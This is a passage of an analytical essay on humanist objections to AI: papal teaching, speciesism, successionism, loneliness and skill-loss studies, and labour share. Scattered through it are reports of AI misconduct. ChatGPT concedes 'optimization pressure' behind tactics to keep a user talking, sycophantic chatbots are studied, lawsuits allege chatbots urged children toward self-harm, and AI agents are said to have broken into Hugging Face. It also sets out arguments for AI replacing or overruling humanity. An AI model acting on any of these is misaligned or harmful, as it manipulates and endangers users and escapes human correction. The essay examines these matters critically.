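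The researchers had also expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but participants who read about AI still thought logic was as central to human nature as other participants did. They placed more weight on the attributes that distinguish humans from AI without placing less on the shared ones.

The studies measured ratings given soon after reading a short text, and Santoro and Monin note that they took place in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. People who use a chatbot every day may react differently. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes later research in which participants who saw an emotional, dancing robot with roughly human abilities then saw other people as less human. When the robot had extreme, superhuman abilities, they saw people as more human. People's sense of being special may therefore grow when a machine is plainly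 different from them and shrink when it is nearly like them.

The AI Effect is not enough reason to dismiss humanism as wounded pride. The participants rated what is essential to being human, not what gives a being moral worth. The religious belief that conscience sets people apart is also much older than computers, so the effect cannot explain its origin, although it may help to explain why the belief now finds a wider audience.

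### Standing: the Pope and the secular humanists

The claim about moral standing has two parts. The first is that people have worth regardless of what they can do. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot prove theorems, yet almost nobody thinks they count for less than a mathematician. If people's worth came from ability, differences in ability between people would have been a problem long before AI was. The second part is that machines lack this worth. A machine that produces better proofs refutes neither part, but evidence that a machine had experiences might refute the second.

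Pope Leo XIV makes both halves of the claim in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He chose to sign it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII responded to the condition of industrial workers. An earlier Vatican note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, dealt with education, health care, work, war and autonomous weapons. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* explains that the encyclical has more authority than the note because encyclicals carry the full weight of the Church's social teaching.

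Leo distinguishes people from machines in paragraph 99, where he writes that AI imitates certain human functions but has no experience or conscience. An imitation can still outperform the original at a given function, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic. A Catholic can therefore accept everything Alpöge and Claude achieved without rejecting any of Leo's claims.

In paragraphs 118 to 122, Leo argues that limits are part of human flourishing. On this view, a person who forgets, grows old and depends on others is not a poor version of a machine that does none of these things. This passage separates him most clearly from people who hope to engineer human weakness away. It also underlies the humanist worry that life would lose meaning if machines removed every difficulty.

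In paragraph 126, Leo insists that humanity must never be replaced or surpassed. "Surpassed" is awkward if he means ability, since machines have already surpassed people at many things. It makes more sense as a rule about what people should aim for. He objects to trying to produce something better than human beings to take their place, even if it could be done.

Two other passages concern power. In paragraph 107 Leo argues that aligning AI with moral values is not enough if only a few people decide what those values are. People concerned with catastrophic risk usually worry that alignment will fail, but Leo's objection would apply even if it succeeded perfectly. In paragraph 110 he says that AI must be "disarmed". A person could support that demand because they fear losing control of AI, or because they fear the people who own AI that does what it is told.

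Non-religious humanists had published their own statement a year earlier, when the general assembly of Humanists International adopted the Luxembourg Declaration on 6 July 2025. Humanists UK drafted the declaration with advice from AI experts, according to its *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025). After a debate in the House of Lords in June 2026, Humanists UK welcomed concerns like Leo's and pointed out that humanists already had their own framework.

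Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) has ten principles. The first, on human authority, is that AI must never displace human judgement, reason, ethics or responsibility, and that decisions that deeply affect people's lives must always stay in human hands. Two others resemble the demands of the catastrophic-risk camp. Under the fifth, governments and companies should commit to long-term safety research that aligns future systems with human goals, and under the ninth, leaders should reduce long-term risks to human survival.

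Pope Leo and the secular humanists agree on a good deal, including dignity, the common good and the danger of concentrated power, but their foundations differ. Catholics hold that God made human beings in his image, which gives them a reason to say that people have a worth machines lack. The humanists' Luxembourg Declaration affirms human dignity without deriving it from anything. None of its ten principles denies that a machine could have experiences, and the ninth extends humanity's responsibilities to other animals. Leo finds value in human limits, while the tenth principle holds that AI's ultimate value will lie in its contribution to human happiness, though a critic can ask why the happiness has to be human.

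### The charge of speciesism

"Speciesism" means giving a being less moral weight merely because of its species, by analogy with racism and sexism. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in his arguments about the treatment of animals. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI and protect human consciousness speciesist and "sentimental nonsense".

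Page's crude version has a serious argument behind it. If two beings feel exactly the same pain, one made of cells and the other of silicon, the pain is equally bad for both, so it is hard to see why the material should matter. If a defender of human standing replies that people are rational, the objector will mention babies, who are not yet rational and still count. If the defender then says that babies are human, the objector will ask why belonging to a species should matter more than belonging to a race.

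Leo would reply that the second being does not exist, because AI has no experience. If he is right about present machines, this answers the objection for them. But a person who relies on this reply alone seems to concede that a machine with experiences would count.

Nobody has settled whether AI models feel anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and belongs to the catastrophic-risk camp, writes in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that models are beginning to behave as if they felt pain and pleasure, though there is no conclusive proof that they do. Their behaviour is hard to interpret because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing about feelings, and would probably describe feelings well whether or not they had any. When the journalist Drew Clark asked ChatGPT why it wanted to keep him talking, it replied that "want" was a figure of speech but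 conceded that there was "optimization pressure" behind its tactics. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark asks whether software can pursue an objective without wanting anything. If it can, even very purposeful behaviour is weak evidence of experience.

Anthropic hedges on whether Claude is a "moral patient", a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, contains an apology in case it is. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* quotes the apology and notes that the company blames competition, limited time and immature science for falling short of what AI welfare might require. The apology commits Anthropic to rather little. But if Claude is a moral patient, the company may be harming it on a very large scale by treating it as a product. If it isn't,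 people may give up things they need for the sake of a machine that feels nothing, and this second fear is one reason some humanists want to ban AI personhood.

Another reply is that it can be right to favour humans even if machines matter morally. Most people think parents are right to care more about their own children than about strangers, and people might similarly owe a special loyalty to humanity. But a father who may feed his daughter first still may not steal a stranger's kidney for her. Loyalty to humanity can likewise justify favouring people over machines in many choices, but it cannot show that a conscious machine would have no moral claims.

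A further reply is that equal standing would not entitle anyone to replace anyone else. Clark appeals to Immanuel Kant's rule to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. If each person is an end, nobody may sacrifice a person just because the resources would produce more happiness elsewhere. The rule could protect conscious machines as well as people. This seems to be the best answer to Page, because a person can reject speciesism entirely and still hold that killing off humanity to make room for happier minds would be a monstrous wrong.

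### Successionism

Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, has been around for decades. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and welcomed a post-biological future for "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), has said that AI could displace us from existence and that "we should not resist succession".

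The view also has an organised following. In September 2025 the market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that when Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The view is unusual, as Faggella's remark suggests, but it has some support inside the industry. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in AI want the technology to replace humanity as the next step in evolution.

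Hendrycks divides successionists into two types. Accelerationists want more intelligence, complexity and energy use in the universe. They argue that evolution has always moved towards greater intelligence and that people should go along with it. Utilitarians want more wellbeing, and would accept successors who were happier than we are.

The accelerationist argument is weak because, even if evolution favoured intelligence, that would not make the outcome good or oblige anyone to hasten it. AI is also not a descendant in the usual sense. *Why I am not a successionist* compares two histories for chimpanzees. In one, some of them evolve into humans. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. A chimpanzee might welcome the first history but would have good reason to resist the second.

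Some successionists present their view as humility about the human species. Sarah Bakewell, a historian of humanism, distrusts a similar modesty among people who look forward to a world with few or no humans. In *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be "Human"*, she calls this modesty a form of anti-humanism and sees an old-fashioned sense of sin beneath it.

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for the appeal of successionism. People who work on AI and believe it may be catastrophic live with a painful tension, so they are receptive to any story, including successionism, in which they are heroes and the future is good. A commenter objected that almost any belief could be explained away like this, including the belief that AI is dangerous. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he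 had in mind, and that those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes. The objection is sound up to a point, because a comforting belief can still be true. Kulveit's account is a better reason to check the arguments carefully than to reject them.

### Hendrycks's case against utilitarians at AI companies

Hendrycks regards the utilitarians as the greater danger, because their view sounds kind and they can discuss it openly. He is criticizing total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus total suffering, no matter whose it is.

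If the energy that supports one person could instead run a hundred conscious AI systems, each twice as happy as the person, the systems would have 200 times the person's wellbeing in total. Utilitarianism would then favor running them. Philosophers have long challenged utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that turns resources into pleasure with enormous efficiency, and Hendrycks argues that AI could make such a creature real.

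Hendrycks finds that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom half accept the conclusion in a paper that calls such beings "super-beneficiaries". They argue that a world full of them would contain far more wellbeing than life as we know it. They describe a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans keep 0.01 percent, a share Hendrycks likens to a terrarium. He also reports that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat specifically to humans. If happy machines replaced all humans, the hx-risk would have come true, but very little would have gone wrong by the standard of x-risk.

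Hendrycks imagines a country that votes to limit the power of AI and keep people in control. Utilitarian employees at an AI company might think the vote would "lock in" a much worse future, and release systems that could overrule it. Hendrycks does not say that anyone at these companies wants humanity to die out, but the employees would be accepting some risk of extinction for a chance of vastly more wellbeing. He cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to get important moral questions right.

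To show that such people have influence, Hendrycks lists leading figures at Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, and says that effective altruists also hold senior alignment positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5 percent because they think AI will be fitter to survive.

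The philosophical part of this argument is stronger than the sociological part. Total utilitarianism does have the implication he describes, provided that machines can be conscious and happy. But Critch's figures are his own estimate, and knowing or marrying an effective altruist does not make anyone a total utilitarian. Effective altruists have also funded much of the research on preventing extinction. A utilitarian who is unsure whether machines feel anything has a strong reason to keep humanity alive, since a galaxy of unconscious data centres would contain no wellbeing. They would also want alignment solved first, because a misaligned machine would have no particular reason to promote happiness, whether its own or anyone else's.

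Hendrycks sometimes writes as though the conclusion were wrong because most people reject it. Majorities have rejected sound moral arguments before, and slave owners would have found impartiality between races just as unwelcome. Better reasons to resist the conclusion include Kant's and the idea, in The Spectator's *The real threat of AI is spiritual*, that the value of human life does not lie in its lack of suffering. If wellbeing is only part of what makes life valuable, the calculation that favours the machines is incomplete.

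His alternative is Eigenism, the view that each individual should weigh the wellbeing of others by how closely connected they are. It allows some concern for AI without letting AI replace us. But people often feel more connected to those who share their nationality or religion, so a theory that simply followed those feelings would, like other defenses of partiality, justify much prejudice. His proposal that the government might one day block utilitarian influence inside AI companies is more worrying, because humanists of every kind have reason to fear a state that can exclude people from an industry for their moral philosophy.

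His democratic complaint holds despite these objections. A few employees should not risk everyone's future on a theory that most people reject, even if it turned out to be true. His main concern is catastrophe, but this complaint is close to what Leo writes about alignment in paragraph 107.

### Does authority follow from standing?

Even if people have a worth that machines lack, it does not immediately follow that people should be in charge. Children have full moral standing, but their parents still decide when they go to bed, and a passenger's dignity does not entitle him to fly the aeroplane. Adelstein's proposal is therefore compatible with this special human worth, since people might keep all of it and live better under wise machines.

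Humanists need a further premise to derive authority from standing. The most plausible one is a principle of self-government, that running an adult's life without his consent wrongs him even if it is run well. This explains why parents are a poor model for rule by AI. Parents are supposed to hand over control as the child grows up, but a machine that always knew better would never have a reason to.

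The case for leaving decisions to people is clearer for ends than for means. If a machine reads scans better than any doctor, a patient loses nothing important by letting it read hers, so long as she still decides whether to have the operation. Taken literally, the first Luxembourg principle might require a human diagnosis even when it is worse, which its drafters can hardly have wanted. The hard cases fall between ends and means, where a person formally decides but can no longer judge the machine's advice.

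The premise is also compatible with machines having standing. If some AI systems turned out to be conscious, they might deserve protection and perhaps some say in matters that affected them, but this would not give them a right to govern us.

The catastrophic-risk camp reaches the same conclusion by a simpler argument. Nobody can yet verify what goals a superintelligence would have, so people should keep the power to correct it. Someone with no view about human dignity can accept this argument, but it holds only while the uncertainty lasts. If engineers could one day demonstrate that a machine was both safe and wise, caution would no longer be a reason to keep people in charge, though a humanist would still object to handing over control.

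## Meaning, relationships and skill: harm without a catastrophe

Humanists fear that people could lose much of what makes their lives worthwhile even if every AI system did what people asked, nobody was poor, and no machine threatened anyone. In that world, a woman's friends might stop asking for her advice because an AI gives better advice. She might forget how to do the work she was proud of and spend most evenings talking to an AI companion. People could suffer these losses even while feeling perfectly content.

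The worry is older than modern AI. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His secretary, who had watched him build the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it, and some psychiatrists hoped that similar programs could treat patients.

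In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished calculation, which a machine can do, from judgement, which he thought depends on having lived a human life. He concluded that people should not give certain jobs, such as a therapist's or a judge's, to a computer, even if it could do them.

### The argument from meaning

In a short form, the humanist argument has two premises and a conclusion:

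1. A life gets its meaning from being needed, from effort and from real relationships.
2. AI can remove the need, the effort or the other person.
3. So AI can remove meaning.

The first premise is false if it means that a meaningful life requires all three sources, because some hermits live meaningful lives, and so do some retired people on whom nobody depends. It is more plausible if it means that each is one source among several, but then AI could take away one and leave a person with the others. The argument still has some force on this weaker reading, because a single product can affect all three. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan her sister's birthday party saves effort, but may also skip a call to a friend who would have liked to help.

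People can be needed for their skills, as a village needs a doctor, or for who they are, as a daughter needs her father even if someone else tells better stories. AI mainly threatens the first kind of need, which any competent person could meet. Losing it would still be serious for people who have few close relationships and get their sense of being needed from their work.

Effort is not always valuable either, and few people miss washing clothes by hand. It seems to matter most when it is part of the achievement. Someone who takes a helicopter to the summit gets the view but has not climbed the mountain. People can still choose to do things without AI, just as they still play chess decades after computers became better at it. But AI makes a shortcut available all the time, and an employer may insist that people use it.

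The argument about relationships depends on whether AI has experience. If Pope Leo is right that it doesn't, a relationship with a chatbot is only a simulation, however kind the replies. The simulation can still comfort someone, and it cuts them off from other people only if they use it in place of human company. Researchers can test whether that happens.

### Nozick's machines

The argument also assumes that a life can go badly even though it feels good. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of this idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an "experience machine" that stimulates a person's brain to give her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank without knowing it. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He thought we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort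 of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people did not make.

Some of that reluctance may be attachment to the life one already has. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave, many preferred to stay. This makes the usual intuition less reliable as evidence, but it does not show that only experience matters, since people who stay may also be attached to the life they know.

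AI differs from the experience machine in several ways. Most chatbot users know they are talking to a machine, and they can stop. Much of what AI produces is also real. If it helps find a cure for a disease, patients actually recover.

Another difference makes AI more worrying than Nozick's tank. Someone who refuses to enter the tank keeps her old life, but if she refuses to use AI, she still lives among people who use it, and they may no longer ask her for anything.

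Nozick's less famous "result machine" is a closer match. It would produce, in the real world, whatever results a person would have produced herself. Nozick thought we would not want this machine either, because it would live our lives for us. An AI agent that writes a man's speech for his daughter's wedding does something similar. But the same agent could do his taxes and leave him more time to write the speech. So the comparison supports only the narrow conclusion that people lose something when they hand over tasks they care about doing themselves.

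### Meaning without necessary work

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he argues that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse. He accepts that automation could cut the link between what people do and the good things that happen in the world, but he thinks people could flourish by playing games. He uses "game" in the broad sense of the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Games can have arbitrary goals and still involve real skill, courage and friendship.

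Nick Bostrom, who helped make extinction by AI a serious subject, considers a more extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024). In his "solved world", machines do everything better than people, and much of leisure loses its practical point as well. If a pill keeps everyone fit, for example, people have little reason to exercise for their health. Bostrom still thinks life could be very good. People would have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could set artificial goals and find purposes in their traditions and in what other people want from them.

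This last idea is probably the best reply to the premise about being needed. If a woman wants a song written by her brother, no machine can supply one, because part of what she wants is that he wrote it. People could go on needing such things from each other indefinitely.

Danaher and Bostrom make a good case that life can have meaning without work that needs to be done. But their solutions rely on people choosing to do difficult things when easier options are available, and on a woman still wanting her brother's song when a machine offers a better one. We can't settle through philosophy whether people will make those choices.

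### Chatbots and loneliness

No experiment has directly tested whether AI removes meaning from people's lives. Researchers have measured loneliness, time spent with others, mood and general well-being. They can ask people whether their lives feel meaningful, but if Nozick is right, people could keep that feeling even if their lives had lost meaning. The experiments are relevant, though, to the claim that AI replaces other people.

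Talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness in the short run. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer helped more than texting with a companion, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

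*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials over a longer period, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or some other outside cause could explain both changes.

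People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This result drew the most attention, but participants chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to 28. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but people whose month was going badly may still have turned to the chatbot more. The trial is better evidence about voices and topics than about the effect of heavy use.

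In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an openly available model to make it warmer or colder. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people found the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the colder versions.

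About 23 percent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. This sounds much like the humanist fear. But the warmer versions did not measurably damage participants' health on average, and "wanting" in this study mostly means sadness at saying goodbye, which people also feel about good friends.

A chatbot can also change how satisfied people are with their social lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss personal matters with an AI every other day for three weeks. Those whose AI affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those whose AI was neutral. They spent no less time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by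 the AI as by the people in their lives, which seems to explain much of the fall in satisfaction. When another 500 people tried three styles of AI, 55 percent preferred the flattering one.

### Two weeks without AI

Most people use chatbots to get things done rather than for company. The most relevant trial for them is Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026). The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84 percent of them mainly for productivity. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, using a browser extension to block access.

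The people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported, while their working hours did not detectably change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, and they now felt more competent and more in control of their lives. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve.

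Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Only about 8 percent explicitly described turning to people in place of AI, but this is the mechanism that the argument from meaning predicts. Asking someone for a recipe also makes that person needed. Zhao and colleagues did not survey the relatives and colleagues, so we don't know whether being asked meant anything to them.

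Everyone in the trial knew which group they were in, and 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group. All the participants had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may be missing. Despite these weaknesses, the trial is better evidence that AI displaces human contact than any study that only compares heavy and light users.

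*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had kept up an intense relationship with a chatbot reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with people. The associations were small. The researchers also measured contact with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others first and then talked more to the chatbot.

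### Children and companion chatbots

The average effects are small, but some individual cases are terrible. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), her lawsuit alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and that Character.AI neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The companies settled with her in January 2026 and also agreed to settle cases brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York.

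Kentucky's attorney general has brought a wider case. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* describes an unredacted complaint, filed in October 2026, that quotes chatbots insulting users and encouraging them to harm themselves. The complaint alleges that at least some users were children. It is not clear how the quoted chats came about. Character.AI says it takes safety seriously and has introduced limits for minors. The company filed for bankruptcy the same month, when it had more than 20 million monthly users.

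A settlement does not establish fault. The survey of court records *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), published by an app company, found that by 25 October no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The lawsuits also cannot show how common such harm is. But whatever the rate, a product for teenagers should respond properly when one of them talks about suicide.

Better safeguards might prevent such deaths without resolving the humanist objection. A companion that always recognised distress and sent a child to a counsellor would be much safer, but a parent could still object to the child's first romance being with a commercial product. No trial described here tested how years of such companionship affect someone who is still learning to have relationships.

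### Judgement and skill

In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, Nir Eisikovits calls the danger of AI existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". He argues that people need practice to judge well, so the more of their daily judgements they leave to algorithms, such as whom to hire, who should get a loan or what to watch, the worse they will become at making them. He also thinks that recommendation systems reduce the chance discoveries people value, and that ChatGPT is ending the writing assignments that taught students to think.

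Eisikovits dismissed the catastrophic fears partly because he thought AI could not plan its own intermediate goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face have since made that claim out of date. His argument about judgement does not depend on it, and researchers can test the argument's prediction, at least for simpler skills.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems and then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, they solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for those who worked alone. But the researchers had excluded weak performers in a way that removed more of them from the group without AI. When they corrected this in a second experiment, the gap shrank to six points (71 against 77 percent). A third experiment,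 on reading comprehension, also pointed to a loss.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants chose their own approach, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

A school trial described by Fan (2026) in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* avoids that problem. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to different ways of practising mathematics. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48 percent but lowered later unaided exam scores by 17 percent. A version that gave hints raised practice scores even more, without detectably lowering exam scores. In another trial that Fan covers, access to an assistant raised unaided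 test scores. She concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill across the population.

Professionals can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly gave half of 52 software engineers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar programming library. On a later quiz without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The assistant had not saved its users a significant amount of time either. The quiz tested debugging and reading code, skills people need to check what an AI has written.

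These experiments are about learning something new. The best-known evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. It looks only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648.

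The study did not randomise doctors' exposure to AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the season, a change in the mix of patients or some other trend could explain the fall. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI period and 27.2 percent after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The less experienced doctors showed no significant lasting change either.

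Both results could be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. This is reassuring for a hospital that might switch its system off, but less so for one that uses AI on most days and works without it on the rest.

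Patients may still benefit overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points while it was in use. If the system is always available and reliable, patients have little reason to mind that their doctor has become worse at detection without it. The doctor might mind a lot if finding what others miss was part of why she valued her work, and detection rates don't measure that loss.

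## Social disruption: jobs, shared truth and concentrated power

A doctor who has lost some of her skill can still put pressure on the hospital by striking or resigning, as long as it needs her. If the hospital stops needing her, she loses that power as well as the satisfaction of the work. The humanist concern for persons therefore extends to institutions, because unions, newspapers and elections protect people only if people have some way to resist those who employ, inform and govern them.

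AI could weaken that resistance by replacing paid work, by making it harder to know what is true, and by leaving everyone dependent on a few companies.

### Paid work and bargaining power

Suppose an employer finds that AI can do half of a job. It needs fewer people for the same output, so it hires less and more applicants compete for each vacancy. Employees then find it harder to ask for a raise because their threat to leave is less convincing, and more of the firm's income goes to its owners. In an essay quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, says that when workers are scarce, they get several offers and can demand better pay.

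American workers received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income as wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 58 percent in 1970, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). Roughly $8 of every $100 has therefore shifted to profits, rents and other income. A narrower measure, covering businesses outside farming, fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Workers can earn more even as their share falls if the economy grows, so these figures are better evidence of bargaining power than of living standards.

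Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026) traces this decline back fifty years, so AI cannot have caused most of it. Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

Economists disagree about the rest. In *Why Labor's Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, Neiman blames technology, with AI as the latest example, because labour's share generally fell furthest in countries where computing equipment became cheapest. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) also finds that technology has played a role since the pandemic, and finds only limited evidence that firms' market power grew independently of it. But New York Fed economists, writing on Liberty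 Street Economics, see a resemblance to recessions before 2000, after which labour's share eventually recovered. None of them separates AI from other technology, so AI's contribution to the 49.6 percent figure is unknown.

### Young workers and call centres

The best evidence about AI in particular concerns people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records from a fixed set of American firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of this age group in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it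 had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing existing ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people do tasks themselves. We would probably see this pattern if AI were replacing beginners.

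Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states another objection in its title. In their summary of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge some earlier differences, but reply that young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall did not merely undo a pandemic boom.

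A general hiring slowdown could also explain part of the pattern, according to research reviewed in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). When firms stop hiring for any reason, the youngest group of workers shrinks because its members grow older and nobody replaces them. But an economy-wide slowdown would not explain why young people's employment grew in jobs less exposed to AI. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, though nobody has established how much.

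The study gives less support to the claim about bargaining power, because so far employment has adjusted but base pay has not. Pay often changes slowly, though, and base pay excludes bonuses and shares, so a loss of bargaining power could still come later or could have already happened without showing up in base pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find widespread job losses either. Total employment at the firms they studied rose about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew about 4 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. Irwin and Brown report an estimate that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, but the researchers who made the estimate say that higher interest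 rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

Call centres are a more specific test because chatbots can already answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide employment in October 2026 at 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, after eight consecutive quarters of year-on-year decline. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work but fell behind after ChatGPT's release. The timing is consistent with AI being a cause but doesn't prove it. About half of the workers there who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and only 10.8 percent reached the better-paid technical and customer roles that are still growing.

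### The argument from earlier automation

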